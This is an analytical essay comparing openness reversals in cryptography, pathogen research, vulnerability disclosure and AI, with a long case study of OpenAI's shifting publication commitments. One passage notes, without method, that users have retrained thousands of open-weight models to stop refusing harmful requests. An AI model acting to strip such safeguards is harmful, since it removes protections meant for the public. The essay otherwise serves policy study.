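# Why organizations reverse openness commitments: cryptography, gain-of-function biology, vulnerability disclosure and AI model releases

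## Openness and secrecy in four dual-use fields

Many organizations that produce knowledge commit to sharing it. Scientific journals require authors to describe their methods, security teams promise to publish the software flaws they learn of, and some artificial intelligence (AI) companies let anyone download their models. An organization can abandon its commitment, and may resume it later. These reversals matter most where the same knowledge can both protect people and help attackers, as in cryptography, research on dangerous pathogens, computer security and AI.

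Knowledge or technology that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends is now called dual-use. The term first described research with both civilian and military applications, and nuclear physics was the standard example, according to *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used export controls to keep such research from the Soviet Union. Attention moved towards biology in the late 1990s, and more so after the anthrax letters of 2001, because published science might help terrorists make weapons.

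In cryptography, the beneficial and harmful uses can be almost identical. In the 1970s the Soviet Union reportedly listened to American grain dealers' telephone calls and used what it heard in a large grain purchase (Kahn, *Cryptology Goes Public*, 1979). A good published cipher would have protected the dealers, but it would also have protected Soviet messages from American codebreakers. In biology, a study of how a common drug works can improve treatment, but *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) points out that it could also help someone adapt a pathogen so that the drug fails. A report of a flaw in a web browser helps the maker repair it but can also help an intruder break in. A language model that drafts essays can write fake product reviews just as easily. Someone with other plans may also be able to modify an AI system that was designed only for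 beneficial purposes (Shevlane, *Structured Access*, 2022).

### What each field shares, and who decides

Publication means making a research result available to any reader, usually through a journal or conference. Disclosure means telling others about a flaw, sometimes first only the maker and later the public. Release means handing over a working product, such as a program or a trained model. An embargo is an agreement to keep a result or flaw secret until a set time. Journals make such agreements with reporters, and security researchers make them with software companies.

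For most of the field's history, cryptographers shared neither their cipher designs nor their methods of attacking ciphers. Kahn wrote that secrecy had been the rule since the Renaissance, when the Venetian Republic's Council of Ten threatened cryptologists with death if they betrayed secrets. Governments kept their successes secret because an account of how one country solved a cipher shows its rivals how to strengthen theirs, and even the news that a cipher has been solved may prompt them to change systems. Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, dominated the field in the United States. A small commercial market existed, but the government classified the most advanced techniques, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

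University researchers who took up cryptography published their work by default, whereas government codebreakers kept theirs secret. The researchers and their conferences decided what to present, but the law gave the government some influence over that decision. Export rules covered technical data as well as devices, so a talk at an open meeting inside the United States could count as an export if foreigners might hear it.

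Biology had one default, which was to publish. A paper on a pathogen can contain the idea of an experiment, its results, the full methods and the genetic sequences. Authors are supposed to give enough detail for a qualified reader to repeat the work. The National Research Council's *Sharing Publication-Related Data and Materials* (2003) describes an exchange in which authors receive credit for disclosing their findings and owe other scientists the data and materials needed to check and build on them. This custom was stronger than the written rules. The Council examined 56 of the most cited life-science and medical journals and found that 45 per cent had no stated policy on sharing data, software or materials.

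US policy supported the custom of open publication. NSDD-189, a 1985 presidential directive, made it policy that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". The government was to classify any result it wanted to keep secret, and authors and editors decided whether to publish the rest. In 2003 a group of editors accepted that they might occasionally have to modify or reject a paper because publishing it would do more harm than good, but they had no agreed test for identifying such papers. From 2005 they could also draw on the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government but cannot forbid anything. Because nearly all life science is dual-use to some degree, the board used a narrow category, "dual use research of concern", for work whose results others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture,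 the environment or equipment.

Journals very rarely rejected papers over dual-use concerns. The American Society for Microbiology told the National Academies in 2017 that its journals had rejected no manuscripts solely for this reason among those received in a year. This may mean that dangerous papers are rare or that editors do not recognize them, and nobody collects the data across journals needed to determine which.

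Computer security has a third kind of default, publication after a delay. The person who finds a flaw decides whether to report it, and to whom. A disclosure may only warn that a program has a weakness, or it may include a working example of the attack, known as a proof of concept. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately to the maker and publishes later, usually by a deadline. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has passed reports between finders and makers since 1988. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) observes that most researchers and makers of conventional software have settled on allowing some time for repairs. CERT/CC's own *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets 45 days from the first report, whether or not a repair exists, with exceptions for unusual circumstances such as attacks already under way. The delay is a custom that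 many people dislike, and CERT/CC acknowledges in *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* that the security community has no agreed "proper" way to disclose.

Machine learning inherited academia's default of openness. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, described a field that embraced open access, with scientists publishing their findings and frequently putting model details or complete source code online. He also set out degrees of disclosure, from a bare idea through pseudocode, a detailed paper, training data and a trained model to source code and a ready-made product. Each step lowers the skill a reader needs to reproduce or misuse the result.

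The trained model matters most in later disputes. Its weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine what it produces. A developer that publishes them for anyone to download and run has released open weights. The following is based on the scale of access in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
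|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Interface with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model by further training on the developer's servers | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model | Llama 4 (Meta) |
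| Weights, data and code | Also rerun the training, sometimes under licence limits | BLOOM (BigScience) |

People often call the fifth level "open source", which is loose usage. Meta's Llama models come under restrictive licences and without their training code.

Developers usually provide what Shevlane calls structured access through hosted use and programming interfaces, which let people use a model under its owner's control without receiving a copy. He compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The owner can restrict who uses the model and for what, and can stop users from altering or rebuilding it to escape those restrictions. He argues that both kinds of control are necessary because a rule against harmful use does little to constrain someone who can retrain the model. At every level of access, the decision ordinarily belongs to the developer, and AI has had no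 counterpart to the journal editor who can decline to publish an author's work.

### Reasons to share

The oldest argument for openness is that other people can check the work. Published methods let others repeat an experiment, and released weights let them test a model for faults its developer missed. Bengio and colleagues note that having more people look makes finding faults more likely but not certain.

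Credit gives individuals a reason to take part. Henry Oldenburg of the Royal Society founded the *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665, and the journal gave public credit for new claims, which encouraged contributors to share knowledge they might otherwise have kept to themselves. Jobs and promotions still depend on publication, and CERT/CC names the people who report flaws unless they ask it not to. But the incentive applies even when the knowledge is dangerous. A biologist who has spent years on a project has a strong reason to resist restrictions when the work is ready to publish, which is why the National Academies thought that was a poor time to decide whether to impose them.

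Openness can also speed up defence. People who do not know of a danger cannot prepare for it, and may stumble into it. Lewis and colleagues add that secrecy can slow the response to an emergency, and that a free flow of knowledge may be the best way to learn which threats are real. In software, for example, the maker cannot repair a flaw that nobody has reported.

Openness also lets more people use the knowledge. Leading AI models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, which few institutions can afford. With open weights, a small group can adapt an existing model to a minority language, or run it on its own machines so that medical or legal records stay on site. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists the diffusion of power among the main benefits, since open weights let people outside a few rich countries and companies develop and examine AI. A similar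 argument applies to cryptography. Kahn found that private firms and individuals were asking for ciphers because they feared domestic as well as foreign intrusion, and a cipher supplied by the state gives citizens little protection against it.

### Reasons to withhold

The most general reason for secrecy is misuse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information, such as a method for making a virus more contagious. A company can train an AI model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can train it to stop refusing. Users have already done this with thousands of open-weight text models, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). The potential for misuse alone does not show that an organization should withhold information, since attackers may already have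 it and defenders may need it more.

National security concerns overlap with concerns about misuse but are distinct from them. A government may want to keep a cipher from the public even if every citizen would use it innocently, because foreign governments would use it too and their messages would become unreadable. Kahn saw that this gave governments conflicting interests, since advice that helped their own citizens protect telephone calls could deprive them of the intelligence they gathered from other people's calls.

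Commercial advantage is probably the most common reason for secrecy. Publishing may help a competitor build a rival product or discredit a company's claims, as the National Research Council warned about life-science firms. Companies still publish because papers attract investors, partners and staff, but they can become less willing to do so when a result becomes valuable enough to sell.

One decision can serve several of these purposes. An AI company that withholds its model weights keeps them from both criminals and competitors, and outsiders cannot tell from the decision alone which group the company meant to exclude.

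### Repair and recall

The four fields differ in what defenders can do once a danger is public. Software is the favourable case. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) observe in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, that it removes the flaw completely, and that it reaches many users through automatic updates. A website's owner can fix the site for everyone at once. When flaws can be fixed this way, a mistaken disclosure does damage for a limited time. Devices with built-in software, such as internet-connected household appliances, are harder to fix. CERT/CC warns that they may need new firmware or physical replacement, which comes slowly if at all.

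Nobody can patch the human body like software. Some viruses have resisted decades of work on vaccines (Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV), and where no defence is available, publishing the means of making a pathogen helps defenders much less. They do allow that the benefits of publication can outweigh the risks when scientists can develop a treatment reasonably soon. Ciphers fall somewhere in between, because users can replace a weak one, but this may be expensive for banks and other firms that have built their equipment around it.

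A general AI capability is also hard to repair because an ability such as writing convincing text is not a programming error that someone can correct. Protecting against its misuse would require readers, online platforms and public institutions to change what they do. Even when there is a recognizable technical weakness, it may be unclear who should fix it. CERT/CC once issued a notice that carefully altered inputs can fool any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard training method. It then had to ask whom to notify, because the inventors of the method could not fix other people's products and there was no easy way to tell which products contained such a classifier.

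The other difference, which holds in all four fields, is that an organization can later publish what it has withheld but cannot take back what it has published. Shevlane notes that the giver cannot revoke the information and the recipients can easily pass it on. In biology, *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* warns that a single well-meaning scientist is enough to release an information hazard permanently. Information can also become impossible to withdraw before it is published, because scientists discuss results at meetings and with colleagues long before they submit a manuscript to a journal.

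Open weights, like published information, cannot be fully recalled. A hosting site can delete a model, which will stop many casual users, but private copies survive and their owners need not install any correction. By August 2026 people were downloading gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, more than three million times a month from one site alone, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

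This asymmetry favours caution when the danger is uncertain, but waiting also has drawbacks. Defenders go without the knowledge in the meantime, and a late, public attempt at secrecy can draw attention to what it was meant to hide. The choice also stays open only for a limited time, because thieves may take the secret or other researchers may find and publish the same thing. In AI that time has been short. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

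## What counts as reversing a commitment, and how to identify the cause

To count as a reversal, a change has to meet three conditions. Outsiders must be able to identify an openness commitment or a settled practice. The organization that changes course must be the one that made the commitment or followed the practice. Its later conduct must be contrary to that commitment or practice. Keeping something secret is therefore not always a reversal, because the organization may never have promised to share that kind of thing, or its promise may have had an exception.

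An openness commitment is a public statement, rule or licence by which an organization binds itself to publish, disclose or release. People can also come to rely on a settled practice that has no such text behind it, as biologists relied on the custom of sharing data even where journals had no written policy. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* describes a similar expectation in AI that researchers will promptly open-source the software behind a paper. But a field's custom does not commit every member, so a company that has never released a model is not reversing a commitment when it keeps its first one private.

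Some reversals increase openness. An agency that publishes its methods after always keeping them secret has also acted against its settled practice.

A reversal must come from the same organization that made the commitment, so a change in who makes up a field doesn't count. If secretive newcomers displace open laboratories, less knowledge circulates, but no organization has reversed a commitment. The condition is harder to apply when an organization changes its legal form. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and, by its own timeline, announced a "capped-profit" company inside the nonprofit in March 2019, with a limit on what investors could earn. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Elon Musk's lawyer later argued in court that OpenAI's leaders had moved staff and intellectual property into the new company and treated the nonprofit as a "shell". If every new legal entity counted as a new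 organization, a company could escape its promises by reincorporating. It makes more sense to hold a successor to the original commitment if it takes over the leaders, staff and work.

Several other changes resemble reversals and can turn into them.

| Change | How it differs from a reversal | When it becomes one |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The organization will still publish, after a set date or event | The date passes without publication, or there never was one |
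| Narrower scope | The organization excludes one category and shares the rest | The excluded category is what the promise was mainly about |
| Fulfilled condition | The promise had an exception, which now applies | The organization stretches the exception beyond its wording |
| Silent lapse | The commitment drops out of later texts, or the practice dwindles, with no announced decision | Conduct has changed and not only wording |
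| Compelled silence | A law or court order forbids publication | The organization withholds more than the order covers, or continues after it ends |

CERT/CC waits 45 days before it publishes a software flaw, and it makes an exception for attacks already under way. Neither counts as a reversal, because the wait is only a delay and the exception is written into the promise. Giving in to government pressure short of an order is different from compelled silence, because the organization still had a choice.

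Silent lapses are the hardest to find, because someone has to compare old documents with new ones. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had changed its mission statement six times in nine years of tax filings, and that the latest version no longer mentioned safety. A reader of any single filing would not have seen the change, though OpenAI did discuss the rewording when it announced a restructuring, and said that the new words served the same goal.

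### OpenAI's statements, 2015 to 2018

OpenAI is a good test of the definition because in its early years its leaders described their plans for openness to several audiences in terms of very different strength. In its founding announcement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) told the public that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish what they did, in papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world. The announcement encouraged publication but did not require it, and did not mention trained models.

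The certificate of incorporation, signed three days earlier, makes a more qualified commitment. In it, OpenAI promised to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", without specifying how hard it would try or when the aim applied. The certificate accompanies OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's registry of charities.

Other statements had no such qualifications. Sam Altman, then co-chair with Musk, told the journalist Steven Levy in December 2015, "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone". In its 2016 application for tax exemption, OpenAI wrote that it would regularly release its research results and "share software it has developed with the world under open source software licenses", according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It also wrote that it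 had no plans to help develop commercial products.

In private the founders had been more cautious from the start. In a June 2015 email in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman proposed an "ongoing conversation" about what to open-source and what not to. That November he planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

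The best-known of these messages came from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, on 2 January 2016. He was answering *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015), an essay that an unnamed correspondent had sent to Musk. The essay quoted Altman's interview and argued that the plan was dangerous. Alexander imagined a careful team that works out how to build a very powerful AI but holds off while it tests for safety. If the team has put its findings online, a careless rival can use them to build the system at once. The danger is greatest in a "hard takeoff", where AI goes from weak to superhuman so fast that nobody has time to correct mistakes.

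Sutskever accepted much of this. He wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for recruitment in the short and possibly medium term. Musk replied "Yup". In March Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, drafted a similar answer for a fact-checker at the magazine *Wired*. He wrote that giving research away was best for now but might not be later if a technology was potentially dangerous.

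OpenAI made a version of this public in its 2018 charter. At the time, it published most of its AI research, but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Sutskever's email stayed private until March 2024, when OpenAI (2024) published it in response to a lawsuit by Musk, as evidence that Musk had never understood the mission to require open-sourcing the most advanced AI.

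### Broken promise or fair notice

On one reading, OpenAI broke a promise. Its leaders said without qualification that they would share what they made, and for a time they did. An early mission page, from when OpenAI had 60 full-time staff, said that it published at the top machine learning conferences and open-sourced software tools. Later it withheld the weights of its flagship models and offered access through its own products and programming interface. The qualifications in the announcement and the certificate count against this reading, as does the plain warning in the charter. The qualifications are the weaker objection, since the interview and the tax application had none. The charter's warning is a stronger one, but an organization cannot release itself from a promise by announcing that it expects to stop keeping it. Such a warning gives fair notice to people who join or give money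 afterwards, but it does nothing for those who already have.

On the other reading, OpenAI had given notice. Its founders never meant to publish everything, its formal texts left room for exceptions, and the charter told everyone what to expect before the disputed restrictions began. According to Snappr News' *Musk v. Altman* (2026), Brockman testified in Musk's lawsuit that open-sourcing was never a core commitment. But the registration form dates the tax application to 1 September 2016, eight months after Sutskever's email, so OpenAI made one of its firmest public commitments to sharing after its leaders had privately agreed that it would not last. The email also went to just a few co-founders, so it gave no notice to the staff, donors and officials who read only the public texts.

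A further difficulty is that the charter gave only safety and security as grounds for publishing less. When OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through a programming interface in 2020, it gave two reasons, which OpenAI (2024) quotes in a comment to a US government agency: selling access would help pay for its research, and an interface would make it easier to respond to misuse. The charter had given notice of the safety motive but not the commercial one.

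The courts have not settled the matter, because the jury in Musk's case found that he had sued too late and did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026). By the three conditions above, OpenAI did reverse a settled practice, and it acted against what it had told the tax authorities. Whether it broke its word depends partly on why it withheld its work. If the real reason was safety or security, the change after 2018 is better described as a fulfilled condition, but none of these public texts gave notice that OpenAI might withhold work for revenue or competitive reasons.

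### Four answers to "why"

People who ask why an organization changed course may be asking about any of four things. The trigger is the event or pressure without which the reversal would not have happened when it did. The stated reason is the organization's public justification. The motive is what the people who decided wanted to achieve. An enabling condition makes the reversal possible or easier but does not prompt it.

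Suppose a company stops releasing its models a month after a rival builds a product on one of them. The company cites the risk of misuse. The rival's product is the trigger, misuse is the stated reason, and the motive may be to protect sales. The enabling condition is that the company can now sell access over the internet. Without that, it could hardly keep its models private and still have customers. The stated reason may still be sincere. Staff may have worried about misuse for years but persuaded the company only when the sales department also wanted to stop the releases.

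The conditions that make a reversal possible get less attention than they deserve. Shevlane, who interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021, looked for explanations beyond the obvious one that laboratories were responding appropriately to real risks. He argues that a field's existing institutions limit the new restrictions it can develop. Under the conference system, for example, a published author can demand a citation but cannot stop anyone from using the ideas, so a researcher who wants control over how others apply the work has to look outside that system.

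### Five tests of cause

A cause has to come before its effect, so dates can rule some candidates out. OpenAI wrote in its 2024 post that it realized in early 2017 that advanced AI would need huge amounts of computing power, costing billions of dollars a year. Sutskever had foreseen less openness a year earlier, so the need for capital cannot have prompted the idea. That need may still have determined when OpenAI acted on the idea, because the charter and the capped-profit company both came after early 2017. Timing is much less useful when pressures arrive together. In 2019 OpenAI set up the capped-profit company and held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2, and the dates alone cannot show whether the two decisions had a common cause.

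Comparing private documents with public ones can reveal motives that the public ones omit. Three days before the launch, Musk wrote to Altman that "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent", a purpose that the announcement did not mention. The main text of OpenAI's 2024 post quoted Sutskever's email but stopped just before the parenthesis about recruitment. However, Altman also made the public argument in private, describing widely distributed AI in his June 2015 message as the version of the future "that seems the safest". TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* therefore goes too far in concluding that openness had been mostly a recruiting tactic. Private messages also need some suspicion, because Altman was trying to win Musk's support when he wrote that one, and parties to a lawsuit publish the messages that help them.

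The restriction should also fit the reason. An organization that fears misuse should withhold what would help an attacker and keep sharing the rest, including evidence of its model's faults. One that fears competitors will withhold anything that would save them time, even if it is harmless, and may sell the dangerous capability to any paying customer. OpenAI's charter makes such a check possible. If safety was behind the decline in publishing, OpenAI should have shared more safety research as it shared less of everything else. But this check can't distinguish between reasons that would lead to the same restriction, as misuse and revenue both would have with GPT-3.

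Comparing organizations can help identify the cause. If a university group and a company train models with the same abilities and both withhold them, the risk they share is a plausible cause. If only the company withholds its model, its commercial position is the better explanation. But companies can also have commercial reasons to be open. OpenAI told the US government that many AI companies release weights to promote their brand, recruit staff and attract outside developers, so a company's openness is poor evidence that it thinks the risk is low. It is also harder to find two organizations that differ only in the pressure they face, because organizations copy one another and people who worry about a danger may choose to work where others share the worry.

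The last test is whether the restriction ends when the reason for it does. By its own account, OpenAI passed this test with GPT-2, because it released the full weights after seeing no significant misuse of the smaller versions. Passing means less if the withheld item has lost its value by then, since the organization gives up nothing by releasing it. A practice can also outlast the worry that produced it. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls the concern about GPT-2 "misplaced" but credits it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", the gradual release of increasingly capable systems, which the company still follows. The test works best when an organization has said beforehand what would end a restriction. Altman promises openness about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but the five principles he lists do not cover the publication of research, so they don't show whether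 the charter's expectation still stands.

When these tests disagree, private documents and comparisons with peers usually deserve more weight than timing or fit with the stated reason. An organization chooses its public reason and often the date of its announcement, but it has much less control over what its staff wrote years earlier and none over what its peers did.

### Whether the reason held up

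An organization can be sincere about its reason and still be wrong, and a company that withholds a model to make money may cite a real danger. Whether a reason was sound therefore has to be examined separately from whether it was sincere. This means asking whether the feared harm was plausible given what people knew at the time, whether it occurred, whether withholding the information kept it from the people it was meant to stop, and what was lost by withholding it.

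Plausibility has to be judged without hindsight. Alexander's 2015 argument assumed that AI would advance very suddenly and that powerful systems would be hard to control. He allowed that if progress were slow and control easy, openness would have the benefit of preventing a monopoly. A reader could reasonably have taken the danger seriously without being sure of either assumption. Altman later wrote that the worry about GPT-2 was misplaced "in retrospect". That remark relies on hindsight, so it leaves open whether OpenAI was right to be cautious in 2019, before it knew what would happen.

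Whether observers detect harm depends on what they can see. OpenAI reported that it had not observed significant misuse of GPT-2, but a fraudster who used the model to write convincing emails would have had no reason to tell anyone, and the recipients might never have known that a machine wrote them.

To judge whether withholding worked, we have to know whom it was meant to stop. A restriction that stops amateurs may do nothing against a government that can steal the information or rediscover it. Restrictions can still have some effect on capable opponents. OpenAI and Microsoft found state-linked hackers using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations and disrupted them, which OpenAI says would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines. This is an advantage of keeping the weights private, but the example does not establish whether the hackers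 simply moved to another model.

The losses from a restriction are easy to underestimate, because many of the people affected never learn what they missed. When an AI developer keeps its weights private, users lose the benefits of open weights described earlier. In computer security or biology, a restriction may mean that nobody builds a needed defence in time. A restriction can therefore do well by one measure and badly by another. The fear behind it may have been reasonable and the harm may never have happened, but the restriction may have kept the information only from defenders because attackers already had it.

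A quiet period after a restriction therefore proves little. It may mean that the restriction worked, that there was never any danger, that the harm went unnoticed or that it has not happened yet. Rare harms make the problem worse. Suppose that a result is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless and that, if it is dangerous, attackers who have it have a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year. If the restriction keeps it from them completely, five quiet years are certain in either case, so nobody learns anything about the danger. If the restriction fails completely and attackers have the result from the first day, the probability of five quiet years is still 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent, for a dangerous result, against 100 per cent for a harmless one. Five quiet years would then lower the chance that the result is dangerous only from 50 per cent to about 44.

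Better evidence comes from cases where the information got out anyway, through a leak, an independent rediscovery or a later release. When Altman called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced in 2026, the full model had been publicly available for years. If OpenAI had never released it, the lack of visible harm would have been equally consistent with the worry being justified.

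## The security argument for withholding, premise by premise

An organization that stops sharing something for security reasons relies on an argument with four premises, even if it states only one or two of them:

1. Publication would give attackers something they lack.
2. They would not soon get it in some other way.
3. It would help attackers more than defenders.
4. Withholding works, and it costs less than the harm it prevents.

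The argument needs all four premises. If attackers are about to find a software flaw, keeping it secret gains little, however dangerous the flaw is. The premises can also hold for one part of a disclosure but not another. An organization might have good grounds for withholding a working attack but not the warning that an attack is possible.

### What attackers gain

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes several ways in which true information can help an adversary. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. For example, the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs, and news that somebody has succeeded can encourage others to try. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a dangerous possibility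 that was already public.

People who favour publication often object that a paper adds little to what attackers can already read. Bostrom's account of attention hazards replies to this objection. An adversary has to search countless ways of doing harm for the few that work well, and a publication that singles one out shortens the search even if every fact in it was already in print. But the same reasoning would justify silence about almost any danger, even when defenders need a warning. Concealment can also attract attention, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

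Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Shevlane and Dafoe call this their capacity to absorb and apply the research. They say it depends on whether attackers follow and understand research at all, and whether the publication contains everything they need or they would still have to invest heavily in equipment and know-how. It also depends on whether they can use defensive knowledge to attack, for example by studying the design of a detection system to learn how to evade it.

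A publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply its findings but not to discover them. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and its limits depend on what the organization releases. Ready-made attack code extends it to people with almost no expertise. A trained model is most useful to those who cannot afford to train one. A highly capable attacker who has read the paper can often write the code unaided, so an organization that mainly fears foreign intelligence services gains little by withholding the code if it publishes the paper.

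Another objection is that a particular result is too crude to be dangerous. Critics of OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 noted that its text was hard to direct, which limited its use for propaganda. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that later research soon began to remove that weakness. They recommend judging the family of methods a paper is likely to lead to. Work on generating images, for example, later became useful for putting celebrities' faces into pornographic videos.

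### How soon others would find it

Attackers who do not get the knowledge from a publication may discover it themselves, get it from other attackers, or read it when someone else publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers ignore the last possibility when deciding whether to publish. A researcher who expects a rival to publish the same result may be right, but if everyone reasons this way, everyone publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a sensible rule for a profession that can agree on one, but an organization that withholds while its rivals publish still has the disadvantages of secrecy and may not prevent any misuse.

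Some of the best measurements of rediscovery come from software. Two research teams studied it in 2017, during a debate over whether governments should keep software flaws for spying or report them for repair. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, used data from a private group that looked for zero-day flaws, those with no public fix, and wrote exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. The data covered more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The share that lost their secrecy because someone else found and disclosed the flaw was 0.87 per cent in the median 90-day period, 5.76 per cent in the median year and about 40 per cent over all 14 years. Ablon and Bogart warned that the choice of interval can make rediscovery look common or rare.

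Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined the records of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered when two independent parties reported it. The first version of their paper gave a rediscovery rate of 15 to 20 per cent within a year (The Hill, *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*). Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, explained that this was too high because many of the Chrome duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person who had reported a flaw twice. They also withdrew a claim about the NSA's stock of flaws, because no public evidence shows what kinds of flaw such an agency keeps. Their revised rate was 12.7 per cent overall, with rates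 for individual products ranging from 3.5 per cent for OpenSSL to 21.9 per cent for Android.

The two studies differ partly because they measured different events. RAND compared one group's secret flaws with those the public later learned about, whereas Herr and colleagues compared reports from any two parties. RAND's group wanted flaws it could use in operations. Such private researchers may look in different places from people who report flaws to the software's maker, and may rely more on reading code than on automatic tools that feed a program junk data until it crashes. Several people running the same tool can find the same flaw.

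Both methods also miss some rediscoveries. RAND's figures don't count a rediscovery by an intelligence service that tells nobody. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that this possibility is the one that most worries critics of government secrecy. Herr and colleagues could observe duplicates only until a fix came out, because people have little reason to report a flaw after that. Some software makers also keep poor records. Two teams found the OpenSSL flaw known as Heartbleed within days of each other in 2014, after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL's list credits only one of them.

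Part of the gap may come from the method of calculation. Ablon and Bogart also estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average, using the 127 exploits whose dates they knew and a model that assumes a constant risk of disclosure. That average implies a disclosure rate of about 13.5 per cent a year, close to the rate that Herr and colleagues found. RAND's lower figure of 5.76 per cent is instead the median of the yearly percentages for the stock.

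Exploit lifetimes also vary widely. A quarter of RAND's exploits lasted no more than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Those that the group had bought from outsiders lasted 1.4 years on average. The type of flaw, the platform and whether the source code was public did not reliably predict how long an exploit would last, though the sample may have been too small to reveal a link. The holder of a secret exploit therefore has little basis for predicting whether it will last. An exploit seller named Brown gave a much shorter average life, about one year, in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*.

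More recent reports suggest that a flaw may not stay secret for long. Google Project Zero (2019), which looks for flaws in widely used software, wrote that it had growing evidence that attackers find or acquire many of the same flaws as defensive researchers. Greg KH (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, reported that different groups were sending the maintainers of the Linux kernel the same flaw within a few days. Another participant in the same discussion had argued that people should treat any flaw a language model finds as already public.

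Those who favour withholding can reply that software is a special case. Shevlane and Dafoe think it is normally easier to find a software flaw than to make a scientific discovery, and that few people outside the AI research community could have the original insight behind an important paper, even if many could rebuild the model after reading it. They also object to judging secrecy by the most capable attackers alone, since a government might reproduce a result that would remain beyond most criminals for years. The reply is reasonable, but neither rediscovery study covers scientific results, so neither shows how much longer a discovery in biology or AI would stay secret.

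### Whether attackers gain more than defenders

Publication can help defenders by giving them a useful insight or alerting them to a danger. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders would have had the insight or known about the danger anyway. A warning is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody has noticed the one being published, but it adds nothing when there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology.

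They then ask how many more people will work on a solution once they know of the problem, and whether a good one exists. A superficial change may remove the weakness, or the weakness may be built into how the system works. Detecting an attack helps only if it lets defenders stop or deter the attacker, and some attacks would overwhelm any defence. Even a good solution has to reach the people at risk, which is slow when many people must act separately, as with replacing locks or changing social habits.

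The case for openness is strong where these conditions favour defence. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argued that publishing software code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to hide and programmers who learn of them improve the code. Swire did not extend this argument to all security. An army, for example, does not publish the location of its landmines, because outsiders could teach it little in return.

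Two of Shevlane and Dafoe's examples show how the balance can favour attackers. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its locks. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have required owners around the world to change their locks by hand. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but disclosure was normal in his own field, computer security. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium helps a country build a bomb without helping its neighbour build a better shelter.

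Shevlane and Dafoe developed their framework because AI researchers were borrowing arguments from computer security. Those who released text generators said that malicious people could easily build their own, that defenders needed to study the attack, and that obscurity gave no protection. Each claim may be true of a software flaw, which can often be repaired quickly. But AI often automates things people do, so its misuse tends to exploit how people deal with one another. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting the useful habit of recognizing people by their voices, which nobody can patch.

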